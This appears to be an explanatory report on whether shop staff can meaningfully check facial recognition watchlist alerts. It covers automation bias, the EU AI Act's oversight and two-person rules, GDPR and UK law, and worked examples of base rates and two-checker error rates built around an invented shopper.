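# Human override of automated security alerts and automation bias when staff refuse service or remove people

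## How an automated alert leads to someone being turned away

Shops, stadiums, casinos and police forces use automated systems to warn staff about particular people. Most of these systems rely on live facial recognition, software that compares the faces of people walking past a camera with those on a watchlist, which also records why each person is listed. When a face is similar enough to one on the watchlist, the software alerts staff that the listed person may have just walked in. Other systems send alerts about objects, such as a possible knife under a coat. Staff then decide how to respond, from ignoring the alert to removing the person.

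This is now everyday practice in British retail. Facewatch supplies the technology to more than 125 retailers and sends them over 50,000 alerts a month (Salivio, *Facewatch launches crime platform with police alerts*, 2026). The supermarket chain Sainsbury's, one of its customers, had the system in 40 stores by April 2026 and planned to reach as many as 200 by the end of the year (Sainsbury's, *Putting safety first*, 2026).

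Operators respond to worries about mistakes by saying that a human always decides. In *We must put safety first in our stores* (2026), Sainsbury's promised that trained colleagues would review every alert before anyone acted on it. In this review, known as the human check, staff compare the alert with the person or the image and accept or reject it. A decision not to follow the alert is an override. The assurance leaves open whether the power to override provides meaningful oversight, that is, whether it stops wrong alerts from leading to wrong decisions in everyday shop conditions.

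Helen, an invented shopper, stops at a supermarket on her way home to buy milk and a birthday card. She has never stolen anything or threatened anybody.

### Getting on the watchlist

Suppose a woman threatened a cashier in the same shop, perhaps months before Helen's visit. According to Facewatch's privacy notice, *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, staff in a shop that uses Facewatch upload her image with a formal witness statement, and the company reviews whether an offence took place and whether there are reasonable grounds to suspect her. Sledge (2026) reported in *Sainsbury's rolls out facial recognition to more stores after crime falls sharply* that a data protection officer at Facewatch carries out the review. The police need not have charged anyone, although Facewatch removes an incident record after a not-guilty verdict or a finding that no crime took place. A record lasts up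 to 12 months from the last recorded incident, or two years if the incident involved weapons, bodily harm or threats of either.

Foodstuffs North Island, the franchisor of more than 300 New Zealand supermarkets, sets out a stricter routine in its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026). Two authorised employees must confirm that a person meets the criteria for the list. The criteria are assault, threats, abuse, damage, theft of high-value items, some breaches of a trespass notice, and helping someone else do any of these. Staff may not list anyone under 18 or anyone with a disability. Offenders stay on the list for up to two years and accomplices for three months.

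The two schemes differ most in how widely they share watchlist entries. Each Foodstuffs store keeps its own watchlist and does not share it with other stores. Facewatch runs a shared national watchlist, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, called a key element of the service in its *Closure letter* (2023). Facewatch limits sharing to what it judges proportionate, but its chief executive told Salivio that retailers who keep their own lists miss more than half of all alerts, the ones that arise from incidents in other stores. Under Facewatch, one manager's account of an incident can therefore trigger an alert in another company's shop.

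Someone can stop the process here, before it begins, by refusing the listing. Apart from later complaints and periodic reviews, this is the only point in either procedure where anyone is asked to weigh the evidence about what the person did.

### From a face to a score to an alert

Helen walks in and a camera captures her face. The software turns the image into a list of numbers, usually called a template, and compares it with the templates of people on the watchlist. The College of Policing's *Terminology*, a glossary from the professional body for police in England and Wales, describes the same two steps in its definition of facial recognition.

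The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains how a neural network is trained to compare faces. Developers show the network pairs of photographs and adjust its parameters, typically tens of millions of numbers, to raise the similarity score when both photographs show the same person and lower it when they show different people. After enough pairs, the network can score the similarity of two faces that were not in its training photographs. Helen gets one score for every face on the watchlist, so a longer list makes it more likely that she will resemble someone on it.

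The software sends an alert when a match scores above a set threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer alerts about the wrong people but misses more people who are on the list. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face recognition product at its default threshold of 80%, and the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for uses such as law enforcement. Foodstuffs began its trial at 90% and moved to 92.5% partway through. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* credits this change with reducing misidentification and the risk of a "computer says yes" attitude among staff. The threshold is now 93%.

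These percentages are easy to misread. A similarity score measures how alike two templates are on one product's own scale. It is not the probability that the two faces belong to the same person, which also depends on how many of the people passing the camera are on the list. Operators' wording obscures this difference. Foodstuffs calls its threshold an "accuracy level", and a Facewatch alert shows staff a percentage of certainty that the images match. A guard who reads "99%" beside Helen's face will naturally think she is almost certainly the woman who threatened the cashier.

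A person sets the threshold in advance for everybody, so it gives Helen no individual protection. Facewatch also checks each match separately, which can protect her. A second algorithm does this before the company sends an alert, and a human analyst may look as well. The privacy notice is unclear about how often an analyst looks. In one passage, Facewatch sends an alert if the similarity reaches 99% *or* an analyst sees a match, so some alerts would reach a shop before anyone had looked at them. In another, a trained employee checks every alert. By July 2026 the company was describing human verification as a regular part of the process.

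### On the guard's phone

According to retailers' accounts in the ECR Group's *Facial Recognition*, a retail industry blog, staff get the alert on a mobile device within 7 to 10 seconds of the person entering. A Facewatch alert contains the new image, a gallery of stored images of the listed person, the match percentage, the type of offence and any warning marker, such as one for violence. Another format, described in Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*, gives a name, time, store and camera image, along with one of two labels, "High Risk" or "Extreme Threat". The alert may therefore give the guard a reason to fear the person before the guard has compared the images.

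In a Facewatch shop, the person who receives the alert then decides whether it matches the customer in front of them. If it doesn't, they press "no match" and the system removes the alert from view. An alert that nobody answers disappears within an hour. At Foodstuffs, two trained employees must each confirm that the faces are "reasonably identical" before anyone acts.

Once staff confirm a match, Facewatch leaves the response to each retailer's own procedure, and its notice allows for anything from no action to an intervention. In the ECR Group's account, retailers had staff either ask the person to leave or give them very attentive customer service, which shows a thief that someone is watching and subjects an innocent shopper to nothing worse than an overly attentive assistant. Staff may also refuse to serve the person, escort them out or call the police. At Rite Aid, an American pharmacy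 chain, employees followed, confronted and searched customers because of alerts. Facewatch announced in July 2026 that it would notify police directly when the most serious offenders enter a shop, within four seconds on average. This leaves the shop's own staff almost no time to reject the match first.

Helen's last protection is her conversation with the manager. If she says she has never been in the shop before, the manager can go back and look again, but may discount her denial because shoplifters also deny things.

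### Three errors that reach an innocent person

Helen has done nothing wrong, and there are three different ways in which staff could still turn her away.

A false match is an alert that names a listed person when the face on camera belongs to someone else. For example, Helen looks a little like a listed woman who threatened a cashier, and the stored photograph of that woman is poor. The system scores the similarity between the two faces above its threshold and issues an alert.

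A wrong-person approach happens when staff confront someone other than the person who set off the alert. In Helen's case, the woman who had threatened the cashier did come back, half a minute ahead of Helen, and the software recognised her correctly. But the manager looked up from the phone, saw Helen at the tills in a similar coat, and walked over to her. TechRadar's *'Shaking from head to toe'* describes a woman who told a meeting in the House of Commons that staff had stopped her because the system had flagged the people walking in behind her. The chance of such a mix-up presumably grows the longer an alert stays on the screen while customers move about. It may grow further if one person checks the match and another responds to it, as can happen at Foodstuffs, which allows contracted guards to help with the response once two employees have confirmed the match.

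In a wrongful listing, Helen herself is on the watchlist for something she did not do. A manager may have picked the wrong face out of the security footage, or mistaken a failed self-checkout payment for theft. Every later alert correctly matches her to that mistaken entry, in every shop that shares it.

Comparing the camera image with the watchlist image can catch only a false match. In the mix-up at the tills, both images do show the same woman, so a careful comparison correctly confirms the match. A second comparison, between the camera image and the customer the manager is about to approach, would save Helen. If the listing is wrong, the second comparison fails too, because Helen is both the woman in the images and the customer. Someone would have to check the original evidence, and the guard usually can't. Facewatch lets subscribers view only the incidents they uploaded themselves, so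 for an entry from another retailer the guard has the pictures, the offence type and perhaps a warning marker, with nothing to check them against.

IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter* explains that the 99.98% accuracy Facewatch advertises covers two algorithms and a human verification stage, but nothing after the alert reaches a shop worker's device. The figure can be true without measuring the risk to Helen of a mix-up on the shop floor or a bad entry on the list.

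### What would count as meaningful oversight

Regulators and Facewatch both rely on the human check. New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner could not be sure that the Foodstuffs software was free of bias against Māori and Pacific people, so it concluded in its *FRT Inquiry* (2025) that shops must use the technology only with robust processes, including human checks. Facewatch tells the public that their legal rights concerning automated decisions do not apply to its service because the human involvement is meaningful. The UK regulator, the ICO, asks in its guidance *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance* for human input that is active and has a meaningful influence on the outcome.

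People disagree about how hard that is to achieve. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a commentator who thinks a simple rule requiring extra confirmation "would probably do the trick", but is itself much less hopeful. Software tends to fail on pairs of faces that people also find difficult, and people are worse at recognising faces of other races than their own.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output too readily. It leads people to act on the system's errors or miss what the system misses. The opposite is under-reliance, the tendency to dismiss correct outputs, as a guard might after a week of false alerts. Overriding an alert is therefore not good in itself. A guard who ignores every alert will never wrongly eject a customer because of one, but will also let in someone the system correctly flagged for threatening a cashier.

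A working test of meaningful oversight follows from the chain, and it has three parts:

1. The person checking has usable information, skill, time and authority.
2. Rejecting an alert changes what happens.
3. The organisation can tell whether the check works.

In Helen's case, usable information means clear images and some way to learn why the entry exists. Skill means being able to compare strangers' faces, and time means having long enough to check before she pays and leaves. Authority means that a junior guard can say "that isn't her" to a manager who is already walking towards the tills.

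Rejecting the match should protect Helen both today and next week. On paper, both schemes protect her today, but a stored photograph bad enough to match her once will probably match her again unless somebody replaces or deletes it. Foodstuffs reviews its entries every quarter and removes those with poor images or too many false alerts.

If staff accept 95% of alerts, the software may be very accurate, or staff may be pressing "confirm" without looking. To find out which, someone has to go back to a sample of alerts and establish who the people really were. Foodstuffs keeps a record of each alert for three years for auditing but deletes the camera image at midnight on the same day, so a later auditor can count the decisions but can't check the faces. Facewatch gives its analysts seven days to check. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking false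 alerts.

The fair comparison for facial recognition software is with guards who work without it, since they misidentify people too. Foodstuffs argues that unaided memory is a poor method because guards forget, change shifts and leave the job, and offenders change their appearance. Those are sensible reasons, but not a measured error rate. The New Zealand trial's evaluator, whom the campaigner Sagen quotes in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, judged that the software probably makes false approaches more likely, because staff approach more people in total. Mistakes can also last longer with software, since a wrong entry on a shared watchlist can get a customer flagged in one shop after another for a year, whereas a guard's false memory of her as a thief matters only while that guard is working.

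## What the law asks of the person who checks an alert

European law puts hardly any duty on the guard who compares two faces on a phone. The duties fall on the company that made the software and the shop that uses it, and most of them involve making sure the guard can check properly. The main text is the AI Act, the European Union's general 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It uses "provider" for the body that develops a system and puts it on the market, and "deployer" for the body that uses it. The Act bans a few uses and lists others as high-risk, which means they are allowed under strict conditions. One of those conditions is human oversight, which Article 14 covers.

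Most of the reported shop cases come from Britain, where the AI Act does not govern how shops use their cameras. Someone like Helen has to rely instead on data protection law, under which the question is whether a human really made the decision about her.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 14, as the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page shows. The article's first paragraph requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. For a face alert, the design includes ordinary details such as how large the two images are on the guard's phone and whether a label like "Extreme Threat" appears before the guard has compared them.

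Under the second paragraph, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This covers both normal use and misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen, such as a guard mistaking a 99% similarity score for a 99% probability that the match is correct. Oversight is particularly important where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, on matters such as data quality and accuracy, so a guard who is also watching the self-checkouts may have to catch errors that those requirements did not prevent.

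Under the third paragraph, oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the context and how far the system acts on its own. The provider can build measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

The fourth paragraph is the core of the article. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

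- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it goes wrong;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button.

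In Helen's shop, (a) would mean that the guard knows a blurred watchlist photograph produces false matches, and (c) that the guard knows what the percentage beside her face measures. The "no match" button gives the guard part of (d). The power to reverse an output should go further than that button, since Helen may already be outside without her milk by the time anyone notices the mistake. A guard who can dismiss single alerts but cannot switch off a malfunctioning system lacks the ability described in (e), although it would presumably satisfy the Act if the store manager had it.

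Under (b), the guard must only be *enabled* to remain aware of automation bias. If a provider explains the problem clearly in its instructions and the guard then confirms every alert on a busy Saturday without looking, it is hard to say which part of (b) anyone has broken.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. A shop must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, repeats the competence, training and authority requirements and adds that systems should include ways to guide and inform the person about whether, when and how to intervene. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

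The guard also needs time, which neither text mentions. A regulator might read "support" to include a second member of staff at busy hours. But Article 26 also lets deployers organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures, so a shop would have some room to argue that one guard and a phone are enough.

### Two people for one face

The Act has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, its term for identifying people from bodily features without their active involvement, typically at a distance. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may take no action or decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. On its plain wording, "no action" would cover having an assistant hover near Helen as well as asking her to leave.

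Recital 73 makes the two-person rule easier to satisfy. The two people may come from different organisations, one of them may be the person operating the system, and the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay. It could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. A Facewatch analyst and a shop guard could therefore make up the pair, so a shop with a single guard could comply without hiring anyone. This depends on an analyst looking at every alert, and Facewatch's privacy notice is unclear on whether that happens. The Foodstuffs rule of two trained employees goes further than this reading would require.

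The Act does not define "separately". If the second person can see that the first has already pressed "confirm", the second confirmation may add very little. The experiments on how a computer's match sways people who compare faces give some reason for this concern. A strict reading would have each of them decide without knowing the other's answer, but Recital 73 does not require this.

The pair must confirm the identification, so the rule targets false matches. It does not address cases where someone was wrongly listed or staff approached the wrong person.

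Article 12 requires logs of remote biometric identification to cover at least the period of each use, the database searched, the input data behind each match and the identity of the people who verified it. Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. With such logs an auditor could check the faces afterwards, which the Foodstuffs records do not allow.

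Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person rule only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Where such a law exists, a supermarket would, oddly, need two people to check an alert before asking Helen to leave, while a police officer who might arrest her could act on one person's check. The Act separately forbids police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, but a check by one person is enough to satisfy that rule.

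### Which alerts these rules reach

These requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act gives an exhaustive list of high-risk uses in eight areas. A company cannot avoid the high-risk classification by having a human make the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems that does not affect whether a system is high-risk. Providers can claim an exemption for some systems, such as those that only do a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not for systems that profile people. Adding a requirement for human involvement is not enough to qualify.

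These guidelines are a consultation draft from May 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the firm expects national regulators to follow them.

A **face watchlist** in a shop is the clearest case. A system counts as remote biometric identification if its purpose is to identify people, without their active involvement, by comparing them with a reference database. Ceiling cameras that check every shopper against a list of suspected thieves fit this definition. A notice at the door makes no difference, because on the Commission's reading a person who merely knows about the camera is not actively involved. The system is therefore high-risk, and the two-person rule applies.

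There is a gap in this, however, and venues and casinos are the most likely to use it. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page gives the example of a facial recognition camera at a stadium entrance that looks for banned fans. The Commission does not class this as high-risk, reasoning that fans take an active part because they have to step in front of the camera to get in. But if the same stadium searches footage from its ceiling cameras after trouble at a match, that search is high-risk.

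This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the rule. The Act leaves out identity checks, such as unlocking a phone or opening an office door, because they are likely to have only a minor effect on people's rights. But someone whom a camera wrongly matches to a blacklist at the turnstile misses their evening out and may be shamed in front of their friends. Under this draft, a shop that replaced its ceiling cameras with a gate and a marked spot to stand on could avoid Article 14 entirely, including its requirement for a second checker, and shoppers would be no better off. The Commission may well change the example before it adopts a final version.

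A **camera that flags theft-like movements** may or may not fall under the biometric part of Annex III. The Commission says that a supermarket system which detects whether a product goes into a basket, cart or bag does not use biometric data if it only recognises objects, so that system falls outside. But the annex also lists emotion recognition, which the Act defines to include inferring *intentions* from biometric data, and biometric data includes the way people move. In the draft's example, a police body camera that infers aggression from gait and posture counts as emotion recognition. Detecting an obvious gesture does not, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion or intention.

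A product that reports "item placed in coat" is probably not high-risk, while one that reports "this person is about to steal" from how she walks and looks around probably is. Both might use the same cameras and much the same software. Classification depends on the provider's stated purpose, so the provider can influence it somewhat through its sales material. Even when such a system is high-risk, the two-person rule does not apply, because it covers only remote biometric identification.

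Weapon scanners are the easiest systems to classify. The Commission says that systems that detect suspicious objects at stations and airports are not biometric if they only recognise objects, and nothing in the annex's law enforcement section plainly covers them either. A scanner could still be high-risk as a safety component of a product that existing EU safety law regulates, but only if that law also requires an outside body to assess the product. Otherwise Article 14 does not apply, and the AI Act's oversight rules do not protect a person whom guards search in front of a queue because the scanner flagged a laptop or an umbrella.

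| System | High-risk under Annex III? | Two checkers required? |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling cameras with a face watchlist | Yes | Yes |
| Blacklist camera at a gate people must step up to | No, on the Commission's draft | No |
| Camera that flags theft-like movements | Only if it infers emotions or intentions from body data | No |
| Weapon scanner that only recognises objects | No | No |

### Why the ban on live identification stops at the police

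The EU's ban on live facial recognition is narrower than people often say. Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act prohibits real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces only when it is used for law enforcement. A supermarket is a publicly accessible space and its cameras work in real time, so whether the ban applies there depends on whether the system is used for law enforcement.

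The Act defines law enforcement as what police and similar authorities do, or what others do on their behalf, to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crime. A shop that runs its own list to protect its stock and staff acts for itself. If the police asked the shop to run a police list, the ban would apply. Facewatch's direct alerts to the police would be harder to classify if such a service were offered in the EU.

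The ban has three narrow exceptions for the police, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. They cover searches for missing people and victims of certain serious crimes, imminent threats to life or of terrorism, and searches for suspects of certain serious crimes. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, adds in *Prohibited practices* that this ban applies only to use, so companies may still make and sell the technology.

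The rule stops at the police partly because the EU already had a law for everyone else. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing biometric data to identify people, with limited exceptions, and according to recital 39 of the AI Act, national regulators have already used it to prohibit remote identification outside policing. In the best-known supermarket case, Spain's data protection authority fined the chain Mercadona about €2.5 million in 2021 over cameras meant to spot people whom courts had banned from its shops. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system classified as high-risk can still be unlawful under other laws. In many EU countries, a shop may therefore be barred from using such a system at all, however carefully its guards check alerts.

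### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The ban on police use has applied since February 2025 and is unaffected.

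So in December 2026 no shop in the EU has to meet Article 14, and many may not have to for years after the new date of 2 December 2027. The amended Article 111 exempts systems already on the market before that date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a watchlist system in November 2027, it can sell the same model to hundreds of new shops in 2029, and neither it nor those shops would have the high-risk duties. Even exempt systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities, but private retailers have no such deadline.

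Makers of face matching software replace their algorithms fairly often, and the amending law leaves open whether a new algorithm counts as a significant design change. The law also gives companies a reason to keep an older, less accurate model, which is presumably an unintended effect.

Until then, the Act's only general duty to train staff is the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which the same amendment weakened. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They must now take measures to support the development of that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual.

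### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions come with safeguards, such as the right to have a human step in and to contest the outcome.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a shop that has a guard press "confirm" will say that the guard decided and the software only advised. *Automation Bias as a Legal Problem*, the page for Hannah Ruschemeier's research project at the FernUniversität in Hagen, accepts the legal premise of that argument, stating that Article 22 explicitly does not cover decision-support systems. European regulators have tried to limit the argument through joint guidance on Article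 22, which says that a token gesture does not count as human involvement and that the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender who received it drew strongly on it. The agency was therefore covered by the rules on automated decisions even though a bank clerk dealt with the customer. Nobody has shown that the same reasoning covers a face match that a watchlist company sends to a shop. If guards act on nearly every alert, the match might be the decision, even when a guard has to confirm it. But the SCHUFA case concerned a probability about a person's future behaviour, whereas a face match compares two faces.

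It is also unclear whether being turned away from a supermarket is significant enough for Article 22 to apply. One refusal may not be if there is another shop across the road. A year of refusals in every shop that shares the list looks more serious, particularly in a small town.

### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new articles, in force since February 2026. Under these, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is *no meaningful human involvement* in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can make regulations specifying which kinds of case do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

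The reform loosened the rules for most kinds of data. Companies may now make significant decisions by machine alone if they tell people, let them make their case, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. For sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies people, the law still forbids fully automated significant decisions unless the person explicitly consents or some narrow conditions apply. Because shoplifters do not consent to being put on watchlists, the human check may decide whether a British shop's use of facial recognition is legal. A company therefore has good reason to call its check meaningful, as Facewatch does.

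The British test has an advantage over Article 14 because it looks at the decision itself. A shop could fail it if guards approve alerts without properly checking them, even if their training looks good on paper. But the test is less detailed. It doesn't list the abilities a checker needs or require a second checker, and the ICO's guidance leaves a good deal to judgment. It is unclear, for example, whether a two-second glance at the phone before pressing "confirm" counts as meaningful. A court might ask whether the guard could realistically have reached another answer. The best evidence would be how often guards reject wrong matches, but few shops could produce that figure.

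The same Act added the phrase to the separate data protection rules for the police, who run deployments like those at issue in a 2026 London judgment.

### Is awareness enough?

Article 14(4)(b) is unusual because it puts a finding from psychology into a statute, and legal scholars have doubted whether it can have much effect. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the consequences of naming automation bias in the law. They mainly object that the provision creates a duty to enable awareness of the bias but no duty to prevent it. A guard may know that people over-trust computers and still over-trust the one that issued the alert.

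They also think the Act puts the burden in the wrong place, because the awareness duty falls on the provider, which designs the software but never sees the shop. Bias comes from both design and context, and the deployer controls much of the context, including how many alerts a guard handles in a shift, who else is on duty, and whether anyone gets into trouble for letting a thief through. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose competent people but does not mention automation bias.

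The other difficulty Laux and Ruschemeier raise is enforcement. Suppose a guard confirms a false match and sends Helen away. The guard may have relied on the alert, or the two women may simply look alike. To tell the difference, an inspector would need to know what the guard would have decided without the alert, and nobody records that. The inspector can check whether the manual has a page about automation bias, so the law would reward companies for writing that page. Breaches of these duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, which gives companies a strong incentive to document the problem well.

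Awareness of automation bias is only one of the five abilities that Article 14 lists, and the article's first paragraph says that people must be able to oversee the system *effectively*. A regulator could rely on that word to ask a provider for evidence that its interface works, especially since Article 9 already requires providers to test high-risk systems to find the right measures against risk. Requiring training and a clear screen is also more realistic than requiring guards to be unbiased, which no shop could guarantee. Laux and Ruschemeier would keep the rule and strengthen it. They want the technical standards under the Act to draw on research into how people work with AI, and they want deployers held to account as well as providers.

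Ben Green, an American scholar who studies how governments use algorithms, is more sceptical of requiring human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and concluded from existing research that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that by promising a human safeguard, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools, while shifting blame for errors towards front-line staff.

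Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify including it in the decision and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives should then review and approve that case. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the provider certifies that the system is fit for oversight and sells it, and the deployer appoints someone to oversee it. Evidence of whether that person catches errors comes only later, if ever.

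Green wrote about governments, so his argument applies less directly to shops. A supermarket has no obvious democratic body to approve its cameras, and the Act's requirement to assess the impact on fundamental rights before use applies mainly to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, so it does not cover most shops. Someone could also object that he sets the bar too high, because an imperfect human check can still be worth having. If the alternative is a door that locks automatically, even a guard who catches one false match in three improves Helen's chances. Laboratory results are also a limited guide to what will happen in a particular shop on a particular evening, so the first real evidence may have to come from using the system.

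The objection about low standards works only if the shop would have installed the cameras anyway, and Green worries that they get installed because a human check is promised. His case against governments fits retailers fairly well, since Facewatch and Sainsbury's both present the check to the public as a reason for trust. The objection about evidence supports a limited trial with a proper evaluation, which is close to what Green wants.

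Biometric systems get somewhat more scrutiny before sale than the other high-risk systems listed in Annex III, because they are the only ones for which the Act provides for assessment by an outside body. A provider that fully applies the official technical standards can do the assessment itself. Either way, the assessment covers the product and its instructions but not the guard who uses it.

For now, practical help comes from national authorities. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published a set of guides to the high-risk requirements in December 2025, one of which explains human oversight to providers and deployers. The guides are not binding. Standards that would carry more legal weight are delayed, and the EU gave delays to these and other standards as a reason for postponing the duties. In May 2026 the Commission said it was preparing its own guidelines on the remaining high-risk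 obligations, including human oversight.

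## When a human check can catch a wrong alert

Whether a guard catches the false match that names Helen depends partly on what share of alerts are wrong, which rises as listed people become rarer among the customers. It also depends on whether the alert changes how the guard sees her face.

### One day in an invented shop

Suppose Helen's supermarket has 10,000 visitors a day, 10 of whom are on the watchlist. The base rate, the share of people passing the camera who are on the list, is one in a thousand. The software catches 90% of the listed visitors and sends a false alert for one in every thousand other visitors. These figures are made up, and a real system may do better or worse.

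The 10 listed visitors set off 9 true alerts, and the other 9,990 set off about 10 false ones. So the guard gets about 19 alerts, and about 47% of them are right. A supplier could still truthfully advertise that the software is correct for 99.9% of shoppers who aren't on the list, but that figure doesn't help the guard much, because the guard needs to know how often an alert is right.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, call the share of alarms that are true the positive predictive value. It falls when the event an alarm is meant to detect becomes rarer, even if the detector stays the same. With one listed visitor a day instead of 10, the same software would produce on average 0.9 true alerts and still about 10 false ones, so only 8% of alerts would be right.

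If the guard holding the phone accepts 90% of the true alerts and 20% of the false ones, an average day has 8.1 correct approaches and 2 wrong ones, so 80% of approaches are correct. The check helps a lot, but guards in this one shop still approach about 730 innocent people a year. If the alert makes the guard more likely to see a resemblance, and the guard therefore accepts half of the false alerts, correct approaches drop to 62%.

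| Who checks | Listed people approached per day | Innocent people approached per day | Correct approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| One guard (accepts 90% of true alerts, 20% of false) | 8.1 | 2 | 80% |
| One guard whom the alert sways (90%, 50%) | 8.1 | 5 | 62% |
| Two guards (90%, 20% each) who judge independently | 7.3 | 0.4 | 95% |
| Two guards, one of whom copies the other | 8.1 | 2 | 80% |

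A second, equally good guard who judges independently brings the share to about 95%, but the pair also reject more true alerts and miss 2.7 of the 10 listed visitors, against 1.9 for one guard. A second guard who copies the first adds wage costs without changing the results.

Dividing the share of true alerts that the guard accepts by the share of false ones shows how much a check helps. The careful guard accepts 90% of true alerts and 20% of false ones, which gives 4.5. The odds that an alert is right start at 9 to 10, and multiplying them by 4.5 raises them to about 4 to 1. For the swayed guard the multiplier is 1.8. A guard who accepts 95% of all alerts, true or false, has a multiplier of 1, so the share of accepted alerts that are right stays at 47%.

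The careful guard's figures are roughly realistic. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) showed people pairs of photographs without a computer's answer. The viewers accepted 69% of the matching pairs and 14% of the non-matching pairs, which gives a multiplier of nearly 5.

### Why false matches are hard to reject

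The ten false alerts are for the people, out of 9,990 innocent shoppers, whose faces the software scored closest to somebody on the list. The guard therefore sees pairs of similar faces, such as Helen beside a woman who really does look like her. Easy pairs, such as a bald man of sixty and a woman of twenty-five, never reach the guard's phone. A guard who did well in a training exercise on random pairs of faces may do much worse on these alerts.

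The guard's mistakes also have some of the same causes as the software's. A blurred watchlist photograph or a lowered head hides the same details from both. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong, and one of its preconditions is that the person monitoring can detect those cues. A guard has very few to detect when the person flagged closely resembles someone on the watchlist.

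Even the 80% is too high, because some people are on the list by mistake and staff can't detect that by comparing the two pictures. If one of the shop's 10 listed visitors is on the list by mistake, about one in ten of the "correct" approaches is to an innocent person.

The same overlap weakens the case for two checkers. The 95% in the table comes from multiplying 20% by 20%, which is valid only if the two guards' mistakes are independent. But both guards look at the same poor photograph of the same woman. If the second guard accepts 60% of the false matches that got past the first, 1.2 innocent people a day still get stopped, and about 86% of approaches are correct. That is better than one guard manages but well short of 95%, even when neither guard sees the other's answer. If they can see each other's answers, one may largely copy the other, which the AI Act's two-person rule doesn't clearly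 exclude.

### Telling faces apart and saying yes

Two guards can make the same number of mistakes for different reasons. One may be bad at telling faces apart, while the other can tell them apart but accepts a match on too little evidence. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s to study how people distinguish signals from noise, measures the ability to tell things apart separately from the readiness to say yes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to human oversight, where the task is to distinguish a system's wrong outputs from its right ones.

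Two numbers describe the guard. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the guard separates true matches from false ones. The criterion, written c, measures how much evidence the guard wants before saying yes, and a lower value means less. If H is the share of true matches that the guard accepts and F the share of false ones, then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Z is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −0.84 for 20%.

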